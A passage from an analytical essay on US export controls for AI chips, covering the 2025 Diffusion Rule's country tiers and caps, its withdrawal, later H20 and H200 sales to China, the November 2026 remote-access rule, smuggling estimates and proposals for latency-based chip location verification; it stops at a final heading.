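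The other way past the cap was trusted status, officially called "Validated End User". Companies from the United States and the top tier could apply for a universal version, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier or the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could have placed up to 140,000 in India and up to 500,000 in the whole middle tier.

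Companies from the middle tier had to apply for national status country by country. One passage of the regulation says that officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting it, while another requires an arrangement between that government and Washington. On the stricter reading, a company with good security could be denied the status because its government had no such arrangement.

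Trusted operators' data centres had to meet the strict standard for cloud services that handle sensitive American government data, and an accredited outside assessor had to check them every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours or respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. Operators had to vet staff, report their chips twice a year and, if they held national status, explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country. The regulation suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered signals from nearby servers, an early form of location verification.

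Other conditions had more to do with China than with security. A trusted operator could have no ties with the armed forces of embargoed countries, and had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain. It also had to follow American restrictions on investing abroad as if it were an American company. An Emirati cloud company with perfect security could therefore have failed to qualify because of an investment in Shanghai.

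BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), no existing model met that threshold. Officials would normally refuse to let companies from outside the top tier have the weights, but companies from top-tier countries could store them in middle-tier countries if their facilities were secure enough. BIS claimed authority even over weights produced abroad, if they were produced on chips made with American technology. A Polish company that trained a frontier model in Warsaw on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send its own model to Prague.

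These controls did not apply to models that their developers had published. Closed models weaker than the best open ones were also exempt, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). This made sense, since there is little point in restricting capabilities that anyone can download, but it meant that any improvement in the best open models, including one made by a Chinese laboratory, would have loosened the American export control.

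### What Poland could have imported

Through ordinary licences, Polish buyers could together have imported the equivalent of 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or 100,000 if Warsaw had signed an agreement. The ordinary limit was half the number of H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI put into a single training cluster, Colossus, in Memphis in 2024. xAI was planning to double the size of that cluster.

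Poland's cap would have allowed fewer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, just under 20,000. Each does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which works out to 40,000 TPP.

That was still a lot of computing power in January 2025. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed, a plausible rate for training, would have done 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But Anthropic cites an estimate by Epoch AI that American laboratories were increasing their training compute fivefold every year. At that rate, the largest training runs two years later would need 25 times as much compute, which would take the same chips about four years. So Poland could have trained a model near the frontier of early 2025 but not the frontier of 2027.

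According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the caps were meant to reduce the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters "at any given time". This resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned for China in 2022.

Trusted operators could have brought in far more chips. One Polish company with national status could have had 320,000 by 2027, and Microsoft or Amazon might have added many more. But trusted operators would have needed special permission to train a closed model above the threshold in a country outside the top tier. They could have adapted such a model, using up to 25% of the original training compute, and run it for customers. BIS also warned cloud companies to check before helping a firm from outside the top tier train such a model, even on machines in America. Poland could have become a large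 host for American AI, but a Polish company could hardly have built its own frontier model there.

### Comparing the tiers with the risks

Sorting countries by risk would mean considering how often chips leak from a country, how well its data centres resist theft, who would use the chips and for what, and whether its government enforces export controls similar to America's. The White House explained the top tier partly in these terms, saying that its eighteen countries had "robust technology protection regimes", but it also said that their technology ecosystems were "aligned with the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States". A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*, reports only the judgement that favoured destinations posed a low risk of diversion, the leaking of chips to forbidden buyers.

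The Commerce Department already had lists of countries it trusted with sensitive goods. Group A:5 contains the most trusted countries, and Group A:6 contains a few others that get somewhat less generous treatment. In the Diffusion Rule, the department used both groups to exempt countries from the licence requirement for slightly weaker AI chips. Comparing the groups with the rule's tiers shows where the tiers departed from the earlier sorting.

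| Country | Tie to Washington | Older list | Smuggling risk in Anthropic's or Carnegie's account | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | NATO ally | A:5 | Low | Middle |
| Portugal | NATO ally | A:5 | Low | Middle |
| Switzerland | Neutral | A:5 | Low | Middle |
| Israel | Close partner | A:6 | Low | Middle |
| India | Partner | A:5 | Possible future route | Middle |
| Singapore | Partner | A:6 | Alleged $390 million case | Middle |
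| Ireland | Neutral | A:5 | None mentioned | Top |
| South Korea | Treaty ally | A:5 | Case of 53,000 chips | Top |
| Taiwan | Partner without a defence treaty | A:6 | None mentioned | Top |

Singapore's placement is the easiest to defend. According to Anthropic, prosecutors there alleged that local firms had arranged to pass $390 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The prosecution is also evidence that Singapore enforces its laws, but a country that so many chips pass through deserves more scrutiny than Portugal. India is harder to judge. Carnegie thought smuggling might shift there if Washington closed the routes in Southeast Asia, but it also wanted India to stop buying Russian oil and gas, and that is a complaint about foreign policy.

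The rule's caps on Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel are very hard to explain by risk. The Carnegie Endowment, which defended the basic idea of tiers, judged that all four presented low smuggling and governance risks. Portugal and Spain are both in NATO and the European Union, and Washington had put them both on its most trusted list, but only Spain got unlimited chips. Capping Poland but not Germany would also have been awkward to enforce, since goods cross their border without customs checks.

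In the South Korean case, smugglers sent 53,000 restricted chips to China through a company in a top-tier country. But the case proves little about AI. Anthropic values the chips at $12 million, or about $226 each, which is far too little for data-centre AI processors. Anthropic also mentions a smuggler who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but those were ordinary Intel processors.

Data-centre security does not explain the rule's tiers any better. A middle-tier operator had to guard its servers around the clock to gain trusted status, while a French operator could import the same chips without such protection, though it would have needed it for the most advanced model weights. If theft had been the main worry, BIS could have demanded the same precautions in France as in middle-tier Portugal. Officials may have relied on the French government to investigate thefts, but they should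 have been able to rely on the Portuguese government too.

The equal national caps are even harder to explain by risk. Switzerland had the same allowance as Kazakhstan, although Washington had restricted sales to Central Asia in 2023 partly because it feared that chips would be diverted from there to China. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Malta. Officials who had measured diversion risk in each country would be unlikely to have set the same cap for all of them, though a single number is easy to administer and individual companies could escape it by gaining trusted status.

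Alliance doesn't explain the list well either. The middle tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members (Carnegie Endowment counted "almost two dozen") and 17 of the EU's 27. Neutral Ireland was in the top tier, as was Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with Washington and ranked below Poland on the older list. Carnegie describes the top tier as America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence network, close NATO allies, and countries with key roles in making AI chips, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

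Washington depends on Dutch and Japanese controls over chipmaking machines, and Carnegie warned that both countries might stop cooperating if the United States restricted their access to chips. No comparable American policy depended on Portugal. The line between the top and middle tiers thus seems to have followed a country's closeness to Washington and its usefulness in denying chips to China more than the danger of selling to it. Drawing the line this way could still serve safety if keeping Dutch cooperation matters more than treating Portugal fairly.

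### Complaints from governments and companies

Carnegie reported in May that India and Israel had complained about Washington leaving them out of the most favoured group. On the day BIS published the rule, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and that it should be able to buy American chips without limits. While these objections were about where particular countries were placed, China's Foreign Ministry objected to Washington ranking countries at all.

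The governments with the most to lose also had the least reason to reject the whole system, since joining the top tier would have given a country like India an advantage over one like Indonesia. The Carnegie Endowment found that the rule let governments negotiate for higher caps but did not mention the possibility of joining the top tier. It suggested making that possibility explicit, partly so that the policy would no longer look like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. But it advised against publishing the exact requirements, in order to keep "bargaining leverage". A risk-based system would need to publish them so that governments knew which risks to reduce.

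Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Carnegie thought some of their opposition was self-serving, but took seriously their warning about losing buyers to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's position was more mixed. It regarded its partnership with the Emirati company G42, which Washington had helped negotiate, as an important achievement, and the universal trusted status suited a company with data centres around the world. Still, in February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to take America's partners out of the middle tier, and he too warned about losing buyers to Chinese competitors.

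With one authorization, companies like Microsoft could have built in dozens of countries, while G42 would have had to apply separately in each. Carnegie says officials wanted to use American cloud companies as "gatekeepers" for AI in countries where they feared diversion. A critic who makes the effect claim can point to this provision, because it would have put American companies between most of the world and the chips.

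Other opponents shared Nvidia's concern for American leadership. A comment to BIS published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American success in AI depended on spreading American models around the world, because companies learn from how people use their models.

### The case for the rule

The best reason to require licences for chip sales to every country is that smugglers can otherwise move to countries without controls. After Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling grew in Southeast Asia. Restricting Malaysia and Thailand too might push it to India or Latin America. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies also set up firms in third countries faster than American officials could list them. They could also rent chips in foreign data centres without moving any across a border.

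This is a good argument for licensing large sales everywhere, including in the top tier, where a shell company is as easy to set up, but a weaker one for caps. If BIS knew who was buying the chips and inspectors could confirm they were still in place, the 50,001st chip would be no more likely to be diverted than the first. Caps do limit the damage if the checks fail, and BIS has few inspectors. But operators that had passed every check still faced milder caps, and Carnegie doubted that the limit of 7% per country did much for national security when those operators already had to meet the other security requirements.

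Defenders also argued that the rule gave companies an incentive to improve their security. The model was G42, which sold its holdings in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and worked with Microsoft to get Nvidia chips. The negotiations took months and frustrated nearly everybody, so officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such deals. A published procedure would have met the access criterion better than private bargaining. But the G42 deal had combined protection against theft with a change of commercial allegiance, and the standard procedure did the same.

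Another fear was that AI data centres would move abroad. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, warned that companies would go where they found cheap power, few obstacles and financial incentives, and that those places might not be reliably aligned with American priorities or easy to insulate from Beijing. A government that hosted enough of the world's AI could seize the machines or demand a say in their use. Carnegie reports that American officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the most capable systems.

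Defenders and critics of the rule disagree less about smuggling than about the fear that a state outside Washington's circle might gain powerful AI. If that is the danger, alignment with Washington is itself a measure of risk, and it makes little sense to ask whether the rule sorted countries by risk or by alliance. A Chinese official would answer that this treats everyone else's independence as a threat. Neither view explains the caps on Poland and Portugal, because nobody in Washington seriously feared that Portugal would seize a data centre for China.

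The rule's defenders also answered the worry about Chinese suppliers. Officials found no evidence that China could export many AI chips, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. Anthropic added that only 20% of Huawei's leading chips were made without defects, a share that had not improved in five years. Buyers therefore had no second supplier, so the rule could demand a great deal from them. Carnegie recognised that this leverage might weaken, and that some governments might see the rule as a "coercive imposition of U.S. values".

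### American leadership as an aim

The official reasons for the rule were closer to the AI safety literature than those given in October 2022. The preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could help people without expert training develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and could support cyber attacks and mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could guide amateurs through making a weapon. Brundage and colleagues had described misuse risks of this kind in 2018.

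But the open-model exemption left amateurs free to use the best published models, so the rule could do little more than delay a lone poisoner. A cap on Poland's chips would have helped even less. The safety reasons explain the security conditions and the control on model weights much better than they explain the country tiers.

Officials also said they wanted America to lead. The White House fact sheet called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the technology not move offshore. It described the universal trusted status as a way to strengthen American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home". In BIS's announcement, Sullivan said the United States had a national security responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and also that American AI should benefit people around the world. The preamble's mention of technological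 leadership is weaker evidence than it looks, because BIS cited it as a reason to give companies more time to comply.

Several supporters went further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that compute was the most promising means to "steer the diffusion of AI power towards America and its allies". In its public comment (FDD 2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, asked BIS to define what a country must do to show "a commitment to upholding U.S. foreign policy interests". By the access criterion, that is a test of loyalty, although defining the requirements would at least have told governments what Washington wanted.

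Anthropic's submission of 29 April 2025 matters most for the charge against safety advocates, since the company presents itself as unusually worried about AI. The company did mention dangers, reporting that its then-newest model gave better advice on key steps towards a biological weapon than earlier ones had, though the model still made critical errors. But it defended the Diffusion Rule mostly by appealing to rivalry. In one heading it described denying China chips as a key part of "Securing America's AI Dominance", and it wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It did not suggest that the United States should use its lead to slow down, an argument Amodei made in September 2026.

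Anthropic wanted the rule to do more than stop smuggling. It said that the caps and domestic requirements would ensure that the building of AI infrastructure "takes place in America and by American firms". It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build both at home and abroad, so countries with AI ambitions would have to invest in American infrastructure and comply with American export controls. A Kenyan or Brazilian critic could quote this passage as a fair description of technological hegemony. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the caps. It noted that a chip shortage was limiting American laboratories, of which it was one, and caps abroad might have eased that shortage.

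Anthropic's audience probably affected its wording. The company was writing to an administration that had made AI dominance official policy, and it praised President Trump's first-term controls several times. A company that cared only about safety might have chosen the same words to save a rule it thought useful. For the legitimation claim, the submission suggests that the borrowing could be reversed, with a safety-minded company using the language of dominance to persuade officials, who hardly needed the language of safety.

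Part of the evidence in Anthropic's submission is also weaker than the company suggested. As evidence that export controls were working, Anthropic cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese laboratories had been increasing their training compute threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American ones. But the first sweeping controls came in October 2022, almost a year after the slowdown began, so something else must have started it. If existing controls had kept the gap growing, that would have been a reason to enforce them better, and only indirectly a reason to cap chip exports to Switzerland.

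Yet Anthropic proposed changes that would have made the sorting depend more on risk. Countries with strong data-centre security and technology controls would be able to move up a tier. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Under it, they would align their export controls with Washington's, stop smuggling and remote access by China, and keep their companies from working with the Chinese armed forces. Anthropic also wanted a lower threshold for small orders because it considered 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, a large shipment to send without review. Under this scheme, Poland could easily have qualified to leave the middle tier.

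### The withdrawal

BIS announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its enforcement officers not to apply the requirements due to begin on 15 May, and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

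With the last reason, BIS accepted the complaint that India, Israel and the EU had made, but not the objection to American control over chips as such. Individual deals soon replaced the tiers. BIS did not claim that the smuggling risk had been exaggerated. Alongside the withdrawal, it issued guidance on preventing the diversion and misuse of advanced chips, especially to China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Officials could evidently pursue smugglers without publishing a ranking of countries, though Carnegie had warned a few days earlier that smugglers would move elsewhere.

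## What do the chip sales to China since 2025 show about the purpose of the controls?

While dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration also rewrote the rules on selling chips to China, reversing itself more than once. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the Biden administration's limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The H20 is well behind Nvidia's best chips, but it is valuable for inference, which means running a trained model.

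Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who persuaded Trump in person that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the same reason on television, saying he wanted to sell the Chinese enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the sales were "a strategic misstep".

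In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in return for export licences.

In July, the same month as the reversal, the administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Phenomenal World quotes two of the plan's aims, to export American AI hardware and services to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and to "prevent our adversaries from using our innovations to their own ends". Selling H20s to China is hard to reconcile with the second aim, and it doesn't fit the first either, since China was not joining the alliance.

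### The H200 and its price

In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to "approved customers in China". He added that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The H200 does about as many operations per second as the H100 and roughly two-fifths as many as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits.

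BIS put the decision into a rule published on 15 January 2026. Officials had until then normally refused licences for such chips, and now they would judge each application separately. The change covered chips below 21,000 TPP, the measure of processing performance used in the Diffusion Rule, if their memory was also slow enough. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

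- Exports could not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The last two conditions concern security, the first protects American buyers, and the cap on volume probably partly serves both purposes. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controls should evolve with technology "while protecting national security". He also said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

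The government collected its 25% share as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, where they were taxed and tested, before sending them to China. The government may have chosen this route because American export law bans charging fees for licences. Some commentators regard the payment as an illegal fee anyway, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

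### How many chips arrived

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals, made between December 2025 and May 2026, amounted to about 6% of the world's AI compute in January, by Epoch AI's count. In six months, BIS had approved more than 17 times as much for China as the Diffusion Rule's ordinary licences would have allowed Poland over three years.

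Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. By May, about ten companies had clearance but none had received a chip, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At about $23,500 a chip, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for the H100, that would be around 100,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number approved. The estimate is rough because Nvidia didn't publish the number of chips or say how much of the revenue came from the H200.

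On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China, but didn't explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

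### Export promotion and the November rule

The administration promoted exports to other countries more consistently. On 16 March 2026, the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency invited groups of American companies to join the American AI Exports Program. From 1 April they had 90 days to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. The commerce secretary would choose among the proposals after consulting the Departments of State and Energy.

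Fudan University quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the program, on its aim: "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI". A ministry in a country with few engineers might welcome a complete package, but its AI would then depend on American suppliers at every level.

Three days before the program opened, the Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule that sorted buyers by order size. It promised that any replacement would not resemble the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. The replacement came in November, after reports of Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

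BIS (2026) said that the rule would keep companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries, and that the government wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for the chips involved if it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

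This list of countries matches the risk of smuggling better than the old middle tier did. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland aren't on it, and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* describes the Southeast Asian countries as transshipment points. However, buyers in the five countries are exempt if they have American headquarters and the exporter reports the sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An American company may well be easier to investigate than a Malaysian one, but the exemption also gives it an advantage over local competitors.

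The rule can restrict what companies in other countries do with chips they already own. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, may need Washington's permission before it rents its chips to a Chinese customer. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

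### Can a control that is for sale be about safety?

The control on the H200 fails the price criterion, because Washington eased it and took a 25% payment. Critics go further and conclude that a restriction the government will ease for money was never about safety. But BIS gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls in October 2022, so the payments can't show that it used safety as a pretext. They do cast doubt on the military reason, at least for the officials who accepted the money.

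The records that Mast released strengthen that doubt. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval for 272,000 chips, nearly a third of the total, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that a university with deep ties to the Chinese armed forces bought H200s in October although it was on an American blacklist.

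The same article describes how officials drafted the conditions. According to a committee summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department showed its proposals to Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. At Kessler's request, Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American agencies. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and nobody has shown that Commerce adopted the edits. Still, officials who saw Alibaba as a possible supplier to a hostile army would have had good reason not to ask its opinion of the safeguards.

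Defenders of the controls can answer that a new administration changed the policy. Jake Sullivan, who had wanted the largest possible lead, told The New York Times that the December decision was "nuts" and that "we are literally handing away our advantage". Trump's willingness to sell is little evidence of whether Sullivan believed in the danger. But a change of government can't explain the reversal on the H20, because the same administration blocked its sale and then allowed it within three months.

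Kessler's remark that controls should evolve suggests another defence, that technology had advanced and a chip that was dangerous to sell in 2022 might be acceptable in 2026. This is the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned, and it would explain why Washington allowed sales of the H200 but not Blackwell. If Washington also allowed Blackwell sales in return for payment, critics would have much better evidence that everything was for sale. On this view, the payment is a tax on a permitted sale, but officials still thought the H200 sensitive enough to need volume limits and customer checks, which fits this defence poorly.

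The Brookings commentary makes the fullest case for loosening the controls. It argues that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was near, and that progress seemed to have "hit a wall". The claim about progress was doubtful in February 2026, and by September companies were using AI to speed up the development of its successors. Sullivan, writing with Tal Feldman in *Foreign Affairs*, agreed that the right policy depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. But both sides discussed superintelligence mainly as something that would give its owner a lasting economic and military advantage. Hardly anyone asked whether selling H200s would make an accident more likely.

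### Dependence as a strategy

Huang himself presents the sales as a way to preserve American dominance. Chinese developers who build their systems around Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to move to Huawei's, so each H200 sale takes a customer and some revenue from a Chinese rival. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he wrote, before his appearance in the Senate on 3 December 2026, that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, since Huang had valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Amodei argued in January that the sales would instead help China's chip industry.

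Huang's opponents in Washington also argued in terms of American leadership. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended controls on chipmaking equipment as crucial to the American technological edge. The Senate Banking Committee called its hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Cai Cuihong's broad theory of hegemony describes this debate fairly well, because American officials presented both selling chips and withholding them as ways of staying ahead.

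Other motives were also at work, though the fee was probably not an important one. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a small sum for the US government. Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review reported in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer accused him of putting his finances before national security. The White House said outside institutions managed the shares independently. Trump's ownership of the shares doesn't show that they influenced the decision.

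Trade with China was probably a stronger motive. In November 2025, Beijing suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States that it had imposed in retaliation for the chip controls. The H200 decision followed within weeks. When Washington tightened the rules a year later, China's Commerce Ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing evidently regarded access to chips as part of the truce, and a control that officials can trade for minerals is at least partly a bargaining tool.

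These motives came from a divided government. BIS announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual phrase for an agency to use about its own rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Trump helped return Huang to his post a week later. The Chinese scholar Chen Hong seems to have been right to blame the rule partly on power struggles between departments.

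The period since 2025 gives little support to the claim that safety arguments legitimize American technological hegemony. Trump's officials loosened the controls against Amodei's advice and defended the change by appealing to American technology and trade. If the controls had depended on safety arguments, someone in the administration should have had to answer those arguments.

### Does Beijing's refusal undermine the claim of deprivation?

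Chinese officials were turning down American chips while accusing Washington of denying China progress. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered them, partly because it recalled the nineteenth-century opium trade that Britain forced on China. According to Phenomenal World, officials quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

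In August 2026, Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent but decided each import separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that same month that China was restricting some H200 sales. In The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

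Beijing's industrial policy protected Huawei and other domestic chipmakers from American competition, at the expense of Chinese companies that wanted to buy H200s. Beijing therefore can't reasonably blame Washington for the H200s stuck in Hong Kong, or for leaving developers in Hangzhou short of chips.

China's refusal is still compatible with the charge of hegemony. Washington had blocked the H20 in the spring and released it that summer, and if China expected another reversal, it had good reason not to build its AI industry on American chips. Lutnick had also said plainly that the sales were meant to create dependence. China can object both to being denied the best chips and to buying weaker ones on terms another government can withdraw. Its complaint is then mostly about who decides which chips it can buy, and much less about how many it has.

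The November rule made the complaint about numbers more serious. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Renting had let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips that they could not legally import, and Beijing could tolerate it because the machines were abroad and did not displace Huawei's in China. How much computing power China loses will depend on how strictly BIS enforces the rule, which had taken effect only two weeks before Huang testified.

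## Does building location checks into chips serve safety or American control?

To enforce the November rule, or any other limit on where chips may go, officials need to know whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Supporters of location verification want evidence of where chips are after the inspectors have left. Chinese regulators suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company might also let that company control it remotely.

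The smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is only about 4% of the world's AI compute but would be about a third of China's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia calls the problem "a drop in the bucket" and says that diverted goods came to less than half of one per cent in recent court cases. But those cases include only smugglers who were caught, and an amount that is small relative to world supply can be large relative to China's.

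### How a delay limits the distance

The most detailed proposal is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, which favours locating chips by measuring how long they take to answer a signal. The verifier, which might be a company or a government agency, runs "landmark servers" in known places. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

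No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the server receives the chip's reply after t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150t kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a query to a chip that should be in Malaysia, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. Even at the full speed of light, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. But a careful verifier would still use the 1,500-kilometre limit, since a smuggler might have a radio link that is faster than fibre.

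A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China, but it could also come from a chip in Malaysia on a congested network. The server can therefore repeat the exchange many times and keep the fastest reply. If no reply is fast enough, the verifier has a reason to send an inspector, but not proof of smuggling.

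The method needs closer servers near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a delay of 0.2 milliseconds.

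GPS is much more precise, but a smuggler can feed a GPS receiver false signals, while nobody can make a distant chip answer sooner than light allows. Brass and Aarne think chip designers could add the delay check with software alone, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that the check needs engineering work but no fundamental research. He sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades by how close they are to use, and puts this one in the second grade, just behind those that governments could deploy now.

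### What the check can't see

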